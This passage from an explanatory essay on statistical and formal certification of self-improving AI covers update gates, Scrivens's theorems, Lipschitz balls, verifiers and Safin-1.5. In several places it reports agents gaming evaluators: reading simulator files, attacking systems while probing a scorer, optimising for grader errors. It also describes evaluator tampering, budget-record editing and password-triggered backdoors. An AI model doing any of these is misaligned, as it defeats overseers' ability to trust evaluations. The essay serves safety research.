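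$$\text{lower bound on the gain}\;-\;\varepsilon\,W_1\;\ge\;-\epsilon_{\text{tol}} .$$

The lower bound comes from an anytime-valid test with a shrinking error level. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the rewards of the two versions, and $\varepsilon$ describes how strongly changes to the agent affect its environment. Developers need an upper limit for $\varepsilon$ to use the formula, but they may have no way of measuring it.

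The tolerance $\epsilon_{\text{tol}}$ allows small losses, so bio-creep becomes possible again. With a tolerance of 0.01, thirty accepted changes could lower the expected reward by 0.30 even if every lower bound is correct. Sengupta presents the safety of the whole combination as an open question. With two strong models, the system solved four or five more of 52 programming tasks. These runs left out the gate for harness changes because it took too long, so they provide no evidence about the gate.

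Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, guarantee a minimum total gain, which is stronger than guaranteeing no decline. Their gate separately evaluates tasks the agent used to fail and tasks it used to solve. Suppose an agent fails 40% of its tasks, and a change turns a quarter of those failures into successes, adding 10 points to the overall success rate. If performance on the other 60% of tasks changes by at most 10 points on average, it lowers the overall rate by at most 6 points, so the overall gain is at least 4 points. The actual rule also subtracts the possible errors in these estimates.

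Let $\Delta_k$ be the minimum gain that the gate calculates in this way for the change in round $k$. If the error probabilities of all rounds add up to at most $\beta_{\text{run}}$, then with probability at least $1-\beta_{\text{run}}$,

$$\text{final success rate}-\text{initial success rate}\;\ge\;\sum_{\text{accepted changes}}\Delta_k .$$

As in the Statistical Gödel Machine, the rounds may depend on one another. The theorem assumes a fixed task distribution, but a second version allows the distribution to change and subtracts the accumulated drift from the guaranteed gain.

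The rule can't validate success rates above a certain ceiling because it counts the whole permitted change on solved tasks as a loss. For an agent that already succeeds on 95% of its tasks, with a permitted change of 5 points and a total estimation error of 2 points, the ceiling is $1-0.95\cdot0.05-0.02$, or about 93%, so the gate can't validate any further improvement. Cai and colleagues also give a rule that can validate improvements above this ceiling by measuring a candidate's actual losses on solved tasks. But they prove that, in the worst case, any reliable gate needs a number of test runs that grows at least in inverse proportion to the remaining gap to 100% success, so halving the gap doubles this minimum.

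In a test with data-science programming tasks, the gate validated only two of 288 proposed changes. On separate tasks, 26% to 39% of the changes appeared to meet the target, depending on how the system had generated them, though many of these may have looked good by chance. But for one rejected change, repeated runs supported a true gain of at least 5.6 points on those tasks, which the original sample had been too small to establish.

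### When a certificate stops applying

Every one of these guarantees assumes a protected verification layer, meaning that the changing system cannot alter the evaluator, the test data, the gate or the budget record. The statistics cannot check this assumption. If an agent edits the budget record to reset $k$ to 1 after each test, every test has a permitted error of 2.5%. The chance of accepting at least one of 100 useless candidates can then reach 92%, although the record shows only half of the gate's 5% budget as used.

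The assumption also requires the system to install exactly the version that passed the test. In the ImageNet run, Wu and colleagues compared digital fingerprints of the model's weights to confirm that the model they trained further in round two was the accepted candidate.

A gate's verdicts gradually reveal the test data, but Wu and colleagues show that the gate can still reuse a fixed pool of tasks if it draws a new random sample from the pool after each candidate is final. The certificate then covers only the average score on that pool. If a system gradually memorised the pool, its average score there would really improve, and a certificate of that gain would be correct even if the system had learnt nothing that helped with other tasks.

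A certificate also stops being valid when the data distribution changes. According to *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng et al., 2020), the usual methods for repeated tests control the error only if all the data come independently from the same distribution. Feng and colleagues point out that a mistake is hard even to define if the ranking of versions keeps changing, because an approval that looks bad one month may look good the next.

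Replacing the evaluator has a similar effect. If developers switch to a new judge model, earlier certificates do not show that the system improved by the new judge's standard. Developers can start again with a fresh budget, but this increases the total risk. With a new budget of 5% every month, the bound on the probability of a wrong acceptance within a year is 60%.

Even if the gate is perfectly protected and the world is stable, the certificate covers only the declared score. The assistant in the earlier example, whose refusal rate fell from 99% to 18%, would lose less than 0.001 of its average score over all requests. If each update also made the other answers slightly more helpful, the gate could accept every update without making an error.

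Developers can prevent this by declaring the refusal rate as a second score and requiring every candidate to pass both tests. They do not have to divide the permitted error between the tests, because a candidate with a bad refusal rate can get through only if the refusal test errs. They can avoid bio-creep by comparing each candidate's refusal rate with that of the first version instead of the latest one. Suppose they tolerate a fall of at most half a percentage point and want a candidate with an unchanged refusal rate to pass with 90% probability. A test based on Hoeffding's inequality would then need about 950,000 harmful requests for the first candidate. A standard paired test would need about 8,400 if the two versions respond differently to 2% of the requests. Developers would have to draw a new sample for every later candidate.

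## Limited total risk against continued improvement

A gate whose permitted error shrinks from test to test may end up accepting nothing at all. Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that gates which classify updates as safe or unsafe must either stall in this way or let the total risk grow without limit. Let $f_n$ be the probability that the gate accepts the candidate in step $n$ if it is unsafe, and $a_n$ the probability that it accepts the candidate if it is safe. Scrivens requires

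$$\sum_{n=1}^\infty f_n<\infty \qquad\text{and}\qquad \sum_{n=1}^\infty a_n=\infty .$$

The first condition requires total risk to be finite. Under the second, the gate never stops accepting safe candidates as long as they keep arriving. Scrivens calls the second sum "utility", but it counts every safe change, including those that improve nothing.

The paper is a single-author preprint from March 2026. A companion paper reports experiments, and nobody seems to have published a reply to either.

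### Why fewer errors mean fewer acceptances

The gate bases its decision on some measurement $x$ of the candidate, such as a test score. Let $\ell(x)$ be the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier $x$ is for a safe candidate than for an unsafe one. Any gate, however it works inside, comes down to a set $A$ of measurements that it accepts. Let $1_A(x)$ be 1 if $x$ is in $A$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\mathbb{E}_-$ be the average over unsafe candidates. Then

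$$f=\mathbb{E}_-[1_A], \qquad a=\mathbb{E}_-[\ell\cdot 1_A],$$

because weighting unsafe candidates by $\ell$ turns their distribution into that of the safe ones. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. In its simplest case, the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, it gives

$$a\;\le\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_-[\ell^2]}\cdot\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_-[1_A^2]}\;=\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_-[\ell^2]}\cdot\sqrt f .$$

The factor $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}_-[\ell^2]}$ depends only on how much the measurements of safe and unsafe candidates differ. If the measurements follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1 and means that are 1 apart, the factor is about 1.65. A gate that accepts one unsafe candidate in a million can then accept at most 0.165% of the safe ones.

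The general form of the inequality, for any $q>1$, is

$$a\le C_q\, f^{\,1-1/q}, \qquad C_q=\big(\mathbb{E}_-[\ell^q]\big)^{1/q}.$$

Now suppose that the error rates follow a power law, $f_n\le c/n^p$ with $p>1$, so that their sum is finite. The sum of the $a_n$ is then at most

$$C_q\,c^{\,1-1/q}\sum_n n^{-p(1-1/q)},$$

which is finite if $q>p/(p-1)$. For $p=2$, any $q$ above 2 will do. This is Scrivens's main theorem: under a power-law schedule, limited total risk implies a limited total of accepted safe candidates. It assumes that the two distributions are the same in every step, that they overlap (unsafe candidates can produce any measurement that safe ones can), and that $C_q$ is finite for a suitable $q$.

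The schedule of Wu and colleagues, $0.05/(k(k+1))$, stays below a power law with $p=2$, so the theorem covers it. For the two bell curves and $q=3$, the bound is $e\cdot0.05^{2/3}\cdot3.6\approx1.3$. The best possible gate would accept even fewer candidates, averaging about 0.6 in total over an endless run in which every candidate is safe.

Scrivens concedes an exception for schedules such as $f_n=c/(n\ln^2 n)$, which have a finite sum but shrink more slowly than any power law with $p>1$. The proof fails there, and Scrivens allows that the best gate may satisfy both conditions. With bell curves, it does. If the means are $\Delta$ standard deviations apart, the best gate's $a_n$ is at least of the order of

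$$\frac{e^{\Delta\sqrt{2\ln n}}}{n\ln^2 n},$$

and these terms add up to infinity for any positive $\Delta$. The impossibility therefore depends on how developers spread the risk over time, as well as on the overlap. Scrivens regards power laws as the practically relevant schedules, but developers are free to choose a slower one.

### The ceiling for a million updates

A second theorem covers every schedule, for a fixed number of steps. By the Neyman-Pearson lemma, the best gate at a given error rate accepts the measurements with the highest likelihood ratios. For bell curves with separation $\Delta$, this gives

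$$a=\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(f)+\Delta\big),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard bell-curve variable falls below $z$. Each further increase in $f$ buys fewer acceptances than the last, so it is best to divide the total risk $B$ equally among the $N$ steps. The sum of the $a_n$ is then at most

$$N\cdot\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(B/N)+\Delta\big).$$

With a million updates, a total risk of 1 and a separation of 1, each step may err with probability one in a million. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.000001)=-4.753$, the acceptance rate is $\Phi(-3.753)$, or about 0.000087, and the gate accepts at most 87 safe updates. The maximum is 9 for a hundred steps and 33 for ten thousand, so a run 100 times longer allows only a few times as many acceptances. Scrivens compares the 87 with about 500,000 for an idealised verifier that never errs and accepts half of all candidates.

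A total risk of 1 is already high. If all the candidates were unsafe and the errors independent, the gate would have a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a total risk of 0.05, the ceiling falls from 87 to about 8.

The separation has a much larger effect in the other direction. The table shows the ceiling for a million steps and a total risk of 1.

| Separation $\Delta$ | Most safe updates accepted |
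|---|---|
| 1 | 87 |
| 2 | 2,950 |
| 3 | 39,800 |
| 4.75 | 500,000 |

Scrivens presents the ceiling as universal and as an alternative for cases where the distributions change over time. The ceiling holds for every way of dividing the risk, but its formula uses one value of $\Delta$ for all steps. A gate that could raise the separation to 4.75 would match the idealised verifier.

### A ball around a trusted model

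Scrivens's proposed escape is to accept only small changes to a model that is already known to be safe. Let $\theta_0$ be the parameters of this model and $m$ its safety margin, for example the distance by which a robot clears the nearest obstacle. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant, which means that moving the parameters by a distance $d$ never changes the robot's path by more than $L\,d$. The gate accepts a candidate $\theta$ if

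$$\|\theta-\theta_0\|<r=\frac mL .$$

The path then changes by less than $L\cdot m/L=m$, so the robot still misses every obstacle. The earlier proof about the first token of a refusal used the same reasoning. In the companion paper, *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a simulated robot with 240 parameters clears the obstacles by $m=0.326$, and the estimated $L$ is 44.57, so the radius $m/L$ is 0.0073. Checking a distance takes 0.01 milliseconds, while a full simulation takes 410 milliseconds.

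The rule "accept if the distance is below $r$" meets the theorem's definition of a gate, since it is a yes-or-no rule based on a measurement. It escapes the theorem because no unsafe candidate lies within the ball, which violates the overlap assumption. Scrivens sees this as a fundamental difference between classification and verification, but the difference comes from the knowledge contained in $m$ and $L$. A classifier given the distance and the radius could do equally well.

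The figure of 500,000 also compares gates that were given different candidates. According to the companion paper, the ball accepts half or more of the robot's candidate updates only if they are about 30 times smaller than those given to the classifiers. At the classifiers' scale, it accepts fewer than one in a million, so a million candidates would yield about one acceptance at most, compared with the classifier's ceiling of 87. If all the changes are small enough to fall inside the ball, a gate that accepts everything also makes no errors.

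The same paper reports that all 18 classifiers failed to meet the two conditions, but most of the failures add little to the theorem. A classifier with a fixed threshold has a constant error rate, so its total risk must grow without limit. When Scrivens set the separation to 2, for example, the best classifier accepted 86.4% of the safe candidates and 18.5% of the unsafe ones, and it counted as a failure because the 18.5% never fell. One classifier that was retrained during the run failed in the opposite way, by rejecting everything after step 42.

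### What "safe" meant in the language-model tests

Scrivens tested the ball on GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with 147,456 trainable LoRA parameters. All 50 random changes inside the ball were safe, and the gate's true-acceptance rate was 0.352. However, "safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below 32.6 on ordinary text, twice its value after fine-tuning. The test did not measure safety in the usual sense, because a model could begin to answer requests for poison recipes without any noticeable change in perplexity.

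Scrivens capped the radius at 2.53, half the length of the parameter vector. The safety margin of 16.3 and the estimated constant of 0.168 would have given a radius of 97. Outside the capped ball, 8 of 100 random changes were unsafe. If the constant were correct, no change smaller than 97 could be unsafe. The eight unsafe changes therefore show that the constant is too low at those distances, unless all of them were at least 38 times the capped radius. Scrivens reports only that they were larger than 1.5 times that radius.

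The guarantee for GPT-2 is conditional on this estimate, which comes from random probes multiplied by a safety factor of five. Scrivens claims an unconditional guarantee only for robot controllers with up to 17,408 parameters, where the constant is calculated. The calculated radius shrinks from 0.009 for 84 parameters to 0.00003 for 17,408. But the sharper of the two calculations uses derivatives along the trusted controller's own path. Covering the whole ball also requires a bound on how those derivatives change within it, which the short derivation in the companion paper does not include.

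For transformers, the type of network behind language models, Scrivens derives a formula for the constant and computes radii that would permit two or three training steps for a model with 7 billion parameters. These radii appear to leave out the factor by which later layers amplify a change, although the derivation includes it. This factor can be enormous, as in the earlier example of a network with 40 layers. Scrivens describes the missing constants as an engineering problem that better estimates can solve, unlike classifier error, which no amount of training can reduce to zero when the distributions overlap. The distinction is fair in principle, but nobody yet has a usable constant for a large model.

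### Moving the ball

A fixed ball limits how much the system can improve. In one robot experiment, searching the whole ball raised performance by 3%. To go further, Scrivens moves the ball. When the system nears the edge, a full safety check establishes the new model's margin and Lipschitz constant, and that model becomes the next centre.

Whether this can continue indefinitely depends on the margin. If each radius is half the previous one, the system can never get further than twice the first radius from its starting point, however often the ball moves. Something like this happened when a simulated robot arm had to avoid obstacles. In a typical run of ten balls, the margin fell from 0.046 to 0.001, and the last four balls added less than 5% to the total distance. The arm had improved by moving closer to the obstacles. Without obstacles, the margin nearly doubled, but "safe" then meant that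 the average reward stayed above a minimum, so any improvement counted as safer.

In one of five runs with obstacles, the gate accepted six unsafe controllers in 400 checks. A valid margin and Lipschitz constant would have made this impossible.

The largest test moved the ball 42 times during 200 training steps of Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with 7.6 billion parameters. The safety check consisted of ten adversarial prompts, and the model passed it every time. But the check ran only when a step left the ball, so the 158 steps that stayed inside were not checked. The "margin" of 1.0 appears to be the share of prompts the model passed. If so, the ball only rules out a fall from 100% to zero, and the model could fail nine of the ten prompts without leaving it.

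With 50 prompts instead of ten, the check rejected 20 of the 49 models it examined. The final model passed 98% of the prompts, which is unsafe by Scrivens's criterion. Either the system installed a model that had failed the check, or a ball let in an unsafe one. Scrivens says the test validates the mechanism, not the adequacy of the prompts. But the prompts matter most for a certificate, because they supply the margin.

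A program can calculate the margin for a robot in a simulator. Nobody knows how to calculate a language model's distance from its nearest harmful behaviour, so developers would have to estimate it by testing. Each test could approve an unsafe centre, so moving the ball also requires a risk budget, and every move raises the same conflict between limiting total risk and continuing to accept changes.

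### How growing samples lift the ceiling

The Statistical Gödel Machine in the previous section keeps its total error below 5% over any number of tests, with sample sizes that grow only logarithmically. This doesn't contradict the theorem, even though the machine uses a power-law schedule, because the theorem assumes the gate learns a fixed amount about each candidate. Scrivens argues that neither a group of classifiers nor a gate that learns from experience can avoid the theorem's limit, because each is still a yes-or-no rule. This is correct if they all use the same measurement, but the machine's larger samples make its measurements more accurate.

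Suppose that each test task gives a result with a standard deviation of 1, and that the average result is 0 for unsafe candidates and $g$ for safe ones. The average over $n$ tasks has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt n$, so the separation is

$$\Delta=g\sqrt n .$$

In test $k$, let $z_k$ be the threshold that an unsafe candidate exceeds with probability $f_k$. The gate accepts if $\sqrt n$ times the average result is above $z_k$. A safe candidate gets through with probability

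$$a_k=\Phi\big(g\sqrt n-z_k\big).$$

For a bell curve, $z_k$ is never larger than $\sqrt{2\ln(1/f_k)}$. A sample of

$$n_k=\frac{2}{g^2}\ln\frac1{f_k}$$

therefore makes $a_k$ at least one half. With $f_k=0.05/(k(k+1))$, the error rates add up to 0.05, while the acceptance rates add up to at least $\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\tfrac12+\dots=\infty$. The gate meets both of Scrivens's conditions, and its samples grow roughly as $(4/g^2)\ln k$. Even a tenth of this sample in each test would make the sum of acceptance rates infinite, although acceptances would become rarer and rarer.

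The Cauchy-Schwarz bound still holds, but it no longer restricts the probability. For normal distributions, its first factor is $e^{\Delta^2/2}$, which equals $1/f_k$ for samples of size $n_k$. Multiplying by $\sqrt{f_k}$ gives a bound of $1/\sqrt{f_k}$, which is greater than 1. Scrivens has a version of the theorem for distributions that change over time, but it assumes a single upper limit on the distance between them at every step. When sample sizes grow like $\ln k$, that distance eventually exceeds any such limit.

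Testing each candidate on fewer tasks can increase the total number of task results needed per acceptance. If $g$ is 0.1, testing each candidate on 100 tasks gives a separation of 1, and a million tests yield at most 87 acceptances. With 2,260 tasks per candidate, the separation is 4.75 and the gate accepts half of the safe candidates. If all the candidates are safe, each acceptance takes about 1.1 million task results with the small samples and 4,500 with the large ones. The small samples require more because nearly all of them go into tests that safe candidates can't pass.

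The conflict is therefore statistical and can be resolved with more data, unlike the undecidability proved in *The Self-Improvement Problem*. Scrivens claims that combining the two conditions has no precedent in hypothesis testing, but the practical dilemma was already known. Wu and colleagues credit earlier work on medical software by Feng and colleagues with identifying the decline in a gate's power to approve good updates.

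### Shrinking margins and invisible harms

The derivation assumes that $g$ stays the same in every test. If $g$ is a gain in a score between 0 and 1, it cannot stay the same indefinitely, because a system can gain 0.02 at most 50 times before it reaches 1. As the remaining gains shrink, the number of samples has to grow much faster than logarithmically. If developers also limit the size of each test, the separation falls towards zero and the gate stalls, as the theorem predicts. A gate can stall because no good candidates remain or because the tests are too small to detect them. Cai and colleagues use shifts in the candidates' performance to tell these cases apart.

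A fixed safety standard can keep $g$ constant. Suppose a candidate is unsafe if it answers 2% or more of harmful requests, and good candidates answer at most 1%. The gate accepts a candidate that answers no more than 1% of a random sample of $n$ harmful requests. An unsafe candidate passes with probability at most $e^{-0.0031\,n}$, where 0.0031 is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two rates. With the same error schedule as before, about 1,200 requests are enough for the first test and 9,800 for the millionth. A candidate at exactly 1% passes about half the time. This can continue as long as new versions stay at or below 1% and the evaluators can draw new requests. If each version moves a little closer to the 2% limit, as the robot arm moved closer to its obstacles, the required sample size grows without bound.

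Larger samples do not help detect a harm that the sampled tasks never trigger. For example, a model might behave well except when a request contains a particular password. If the evaluators' requests never contain it, the model produces the same results as a safe one, so $g=0$ and the separation $g\sqrt n$ is zero for every $n$. The gate then accepts safe and unsafe candidates at the same rate. If its rates of accepting unsafe candidates have a finite sum, its rates of accepting safe candidates must have the same finite sum.

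Very rare harms are nearly as difficult. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) defines an "evidential ceiling", the largest factor by which one result from an affordable test can change the odds that risk is elevated rather than acceptable. Suppose a dangerous model causes harm once in a million trials, a safe one never does, and developers can afford 10,000 trials. The dangerous model has a 99% chance of passing them all, so a perfect result changes the odds by only 1%.

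The ball has a similar limitation, because using a Lipschitz constant means assuming that small changes have small effects. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (2026) examines a certificate based on the same kind of assumption for programs that predict how an environment behaves. The dangerous case was a "reset" mode in which the behaviour jumps, so no finite constant applies and the certificate does not cover it. The certificate was valid elsewhere, but only 1.9% of the planner's queries fell within the certified region.

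## What certification could mean for real training runs

Every guarantee depends on premises about the loop, just as the ball around a trusted model depends on an estimate of how fast behaviour changes. To see how well such premises hold in practice, suppose a company trains a coding model by reinforcement learning on 20,000 programming tasks. People wrote 2,000 of them, and the previous version of the model wrote the other 18,000, along with a grader for each. A grader is a short program, or a set of instructions for a judge model, that decides whether an answer succeeds. The new version attempts each task many times, the graders score the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A gate then compares the finished candidate with the incumbent, and the winner helps to write the tasks and graders for the next run.

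The example is invented, but the need for verifiers is real. According to *Veritas* (2026), a self-improvement loop needs a verifier for every task it learns from, and most tasks from real-world use have none. If people cannot write verifiers fast enough, models will have to write them.

### Checking the premises

| Premise | Needed for | State in the example loop |
|---|---|---|
| A known share of real data | stability theorems for synthetic data | Developers can log who wrote each task. Nobody can check how much model-written text the older web data contained. |
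| A fixed, measurable specification | every certificate | Achievable for a narrow property, such as a refusal rate on a stated collection. Nobody has one for "safe to use". |
| Fresh test data | statistical gates | Achievable if people keep supplying tests that no version has seen. |
| A stable distribution | statistical gates, convergence theorems | Achievable for a fixed test collection. Fails for users, who bring new tasks to a better model. |
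| An evaluator the system cannot influence | every gate | Fails during training, because an earlier version wrote 90% of the graders. Largely achievable for the gate, but hard to check completely. |

The stability theorems would not apply to this run even with a perfect log of the data, because they cover models that fit a mixture of real and synthetic samples, and this run trains only on the model's own attempts. The human-written graders supply the outside judgement, but their influence can be much smaller than their share of the tasks. As in a filtering loop, only differences between scores change the model. Suppose the model already succeeds in 98% of its attempts at the human-written tasks and 50% at the others. A pass-or-fail score with success rate $p$ has variance $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.02 for the human-written tasks and 0.25 for the rest. The human-written tasks then make up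 10% of the run but contribute less than 1% of the variance that drives learning.

Developers can easily settle on a specification for the gate if it concerns something countable. But a measurement can stop fitting its purpose as the system improves. A survey of self-improving robots, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (Luo, Bai and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of a robot learning to grasp. At first it mostly misses the object, so a sensor that registers whether the object has left the table is a good test. A more capable robot may lift the object every time but crush it. The original goal was a secure lift without damage. Adding a force sensor would measure that goal better, whereas ignoring the damage in favour of speed would change the goal. A refusal test has the same problem when a new version acquires abilities that its existing requests don't cover.

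Reused tests can overstate a system's ability. In RLE-Bench, one of the benchmarks that Luo and colleagues review, coding agents improved on the development tests they could query but lost 19 to 41 points out of 100 on hidden variations in a simulator.

*SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026; not the group that wrote about Moltbook) shows how narrow a stable setting can be. Language models write control programs for robots, run them, and save what works for later tasks. The experimenters took programs that Claude Opus 5 had developed in a simulator and tested them with added hardware faults. With faults that left the main camera in place, the programs succeeded 90% of the time. When the camera moved, success fell to 9%, because the programs assumed its old position. A certificate for the first setting would not have applied in the second. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for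 robots, describes the statistical version of this problem. One failure detector comes with a limit on false alarms, but the limit can fail when the robot gets tasks that were absent from the calibration data.

A loop that generates its own tasks also determines the distribution it practises on. The agents in SEAR reset the scene themselves between attempts on a real two-armed robot. Six practice runs ended because the agent had succeeded ten times in a row, but only one of the resulting programs then succeeded on all ten scenes that a human operator set up, and two succeeded on only four each. In a task where the robot pushed a T-shaped block into position, 10 of Opus 5's 64 practice scenes required a turn of more than 90 degrees, compared with 6 of the operator's 10. A program that succeeded on all of the smaller turns and half of the larger ones would succeed on 92% of those practice scenes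 but only 70% of the operator's.

The stopping rule adds to the problem. A program that succeeds 75% of the time has a 6% chance of succeeding on all ten of a given ten attempts, but if it keeps practising, it will reach ten successes in a row after 67 attempts on average. The coding model's graders could mislead its developers in the same way if the previous version mostly wrote tasks it could already solve.

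### A verifier that mostly passed failures

The evaluator is probably the weakest premise. Luo and colleagues cite a case from SEAR in which an agent saved a verifier that was wrong on 91% of the later attempts it passed. The original account explains how this happened.

In this part of the study, the agents practised in a simulator without an outside judge and had to build their own test of success. In its first session, one run of Opus 5 built a verifier to check whether an object was in the right place, and calibrated it on 16 attempts. Three of these had failed, and nothing had moved in any of the three. A verifier that counted any movement as success would therefore have classified all 16 correctly. The verifier went on to pass 699 attempts, 91% of them wrongly. Its verdict also determined when to stop, so 637 attempts ended without another try at grasping. The agent stored the verdict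 in its memory as a fact, which carried over to every later session. The run scored 4.6%, while two runs with the same setup but without this verifier scored 15.5% and 23.6%.

Part of that gap may be due to chance, since two runs of another model with identical setups ended almost 21 points apart. A single case also can't show how common such failures are. But the calibration could not have justified so much trust. Even if the three failures had been a random sample and the verifier had rejected them all, the share of failures it would pass could still have been as high as 63%, at 95% confidence, since $0.37^3\approx 0.05$.

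Such a verifier does the most damage while the system is weak. Suppose that 5% of attempts succeed, and that the verifier passes all of these and half of the failures. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 50 successes and 475 failures, so about 90% of its passes are wrong. In SEAR, an outside audit of just three of the 699 passes, chosen at random, would almost certainly have revealed the problem, since the chance that all three were genuine successes was less than one in a thousand.

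Model-written graders can also err in the opposite direction. On Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents that work at a command line, *Veritas* found that model-written graders err mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official graders more often accept wrong ones. As in the earlier filtering example, rejecting correct answers is usually the less harmful error. But *Veritas* compares only single verdicts and leaves testing inside a self-improvement loop to future work.

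The errors described so far can occur without interference with the evaluator. Luo and colleagues also distinguish tampering with an evaluator from tampering with what it observes. A robot could edit the program that checks its grasp, or move the camera so that a slipping grasp is out of view. In the coding example, write protection would stop a candidate from changing the test files, but not from printing a message that a judge model mistakes for a successful test.

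Wang and colleagues ran their final judge in a separate container, tested programs from starting positions that the agents had never seen, and did not count any success that a program reported for itself. Agents still got around these protections, for example by reading the shapes of objects from the simulator's files.

In a more serious case in July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked another company's systems during a security evaluation. METR investigated and judged in August that the agents had mainly been trying to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked. Reinforcement learning would strengthen such behaviour whenever it led to higher scores, although an incident during an evaluation is not direct evidence about training.

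A loop can exploit its evaluator without gaining access to it. Luo and colleagues describe a simulated study in which an agent developed new skills over 123 rounds. Its changes kept passing their tests, but it never succeeded at the target task, partly because it had optimised for the evaluator's errors.

For the coding model, people could write the gate's tests and store those tests, along with the judge and the records, in a protected verification layer. The judge might still not be independent. If it is built from the same base model as the candidate, it may share the candidate's blind spots, and data from a related model can pass on traits that nobody sees in the text. Developers can test for known forms of dependence, but no test rules out every form.

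### What Safin-1.5 proves and what it measures

*Safin-1.5* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, combines recursive safety training with formal proofs. Its theorem concerns a separate tool that the model uses only for logical reasoning tasks, although the paper's full title includes the phrase "verifiable reasoning for recursive safety improvement".

The tool translates a problem into formal logic and searches for a proof. If the translation leaves a gap, a language model judges whether a linking statement is reasonable. In the paper's example, the premises imply that Harry is smarter, and the question is whether he is smarter than before. The formal system treats these as unrelated properties, so the language model has to accept that the first implies the second. By the theorem, whenever the search finds a proof, the conclusion follows from the formal premises and the accepted links.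 The theorem does not cover mistakes in the translation or the links. The whole system got 89% of the answers right on FOLIO, a set of human-written logic problems. That score includes problems where it found no proof and fell back on ordinary reasoning.

The theorem therefore gives no guarantee about the model's weights or its training loop. The paper suggests that the tool could check particular claims about each new model, but does not report such a check.

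The evidence about safety comes from measurements. The training loop is the subject of a separate paper by Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *ReSI*. In each round, automated attackers try to make the current model give harmful answers, and the successful attacks become training material. The system tries out different training recipes on a small scale and trains the most promising ones in full. A candidate $M'$ passes the gate if

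$$g(M')>0,\qquad B(M')\ge B(M_0)-\epsilon,\qquad I(M')\ge I(M_0)-\epsilon .$$

Here $g$ is the measured drop in attack success rate relative to the current model, $B$ is the share of harmless requests that the model answers in full, and $I$ is its instruction-following score. $M_0$ is the first model and $\epsilon$ is a tolerance. The candidate with the largest $g$ becomes the next model. Zheng and colleagues call the loop recursive in a bounded sense, because only the model changes between rounds. The search procedure and evaluation protocol stay fixed, which avoids the difficulty of an update operator that rewrites itself.

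Comparing $B$ and $I$ with the first model also prevents bio-creep in those two scores. However, *Safin-1.5* describes an exception for attacks. If the current model already resists most of the original attacks, the loop measures progress on harder ones. A candidate may then be slightly worse than the current model on the original attacks, so bio-creep remains possible on those attacks.

The gate has no error probability or risk budget. It requires only that the measured attack success rate falls, and choosing the largest of many measured gains favours lucky candidates. Suppose that 10% of attacks on each of 20 candidates would succeed in the long run. If the developers test each candidate on a separate sample of 500 attacks, the lowest measured rate will on average be about 2.5 percentage points below the true rate.

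A stricter gate might stop the loop. In a constructed simulation that Luo and colleagues review, a gate with a conservative confidence bound accepted no updates, while a less conservative statistical test accepted 31.6%. In separate runs, a system that adopted every update learned best. But in another experiment, accepting every revision made a robot agent worse within a few rounds. Keeping only revisions that outperformed the current version raised its success rate from 51% to 67%.

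The table shows how often attacks succeeded before and after the safety loop. Before the loop, the developers had moved dangerous biological and cyber knowledge into separate parts of the network and removed those parts from the public version.

| Measure | Safin-1 | After removing knowledge | Safin-1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak attacks | 2.1% | 2.1% | 1.2% |
| HarmBench attacks | 0.25% | 1.0% | 1.25% |
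| H-CoT attacks | 82% | 64% | 14% |
| X-Teaming attacks | 64.8% | not reported | 32.1% |
| Harmless requests answered in full | 88.4% | 95.2% | 86.8% |

The fall on H-CoT is the largest, but it is weaker evidence than it seems. The developers used H-CoT data to develop training recipes and choose between versions of the model, although *Safin-1.5* presents H-CoT as an unseen kind of attack because the automated attackers did not use it. A fixed training method without the loop also reached 14% from the same starting point. Every published H-CoT figure is an even percentage, which suggests a test of about 50 attacks. If so, the true rate could be between about 6% and 27%.

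The X-Teaming result is better evidence, since neither the attackers nor the selection process used these attacks. X-Teaming adapts its approach over several turns of conversation, and it succeeded against four leading models from other companies 57% to 85% of the time. Its 32% success rate here is lower, but still high for a model that might receive such attacks every day. The model also became less helpful, fully answering a share of harmless requests 8.4 percentage points lower than the version that entered the loop did. Most of this loss does not show up in the comparison with Safin-1.

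The removal of dangerous knowledge is the most interesting result for repeated updates. When the developers suppressed the knowledge with an ordinary method, later training on general data raised the score on a test of dangerous biological knowledge from 56.9% to 81.7%, almost the original level. When they used the removable parts instead, they put the parts back for training and took them out again before release. The public version kept about 90% of the reduction and scored 40.8%, where guessing would give 25%. After the safety loop, it scored 43.7%. The paper's wording implies that the loop ran for only one round, so this result can't show whether such small increases would add up. *Safin-1.5* leaves longer sequences of updates to future work.

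### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes proofs that cover an AI system's effects on the world. The approach requires a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, and a specification of which effects are acceptable. A verifier then has to produce a checkable proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. The proof may give a limit on the probability of harm instead of ruling harm out. The British research agency ARIA has funded work on this approach under the name Safeguarded AI.

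For some properties of the coding model, all of this is feasible. The world model could describe the computer's file system, and the specification could require that nothing outside the project folder changes. If every write goes through a small program that checks the location, developers only have to prove that this program is correct. They can then retrain the model as often as they like without repeating the proof, which is a considerable advantage in a recursive loop.

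But the model could still write software that harms its users without touching a forbidden file. To rule this out, the world model would have to include the users, which raises the same difficulty as the axioms of a Gödel machine. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that proofs about symbolic models hold in the physical world only as far as the models are accurate, and that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model well enough. Robotics supports the first point. Luo and colleagues note that controllers with mathematical safety guarantees still depend on assumptions about sensors, motors, delays and operating conditions.

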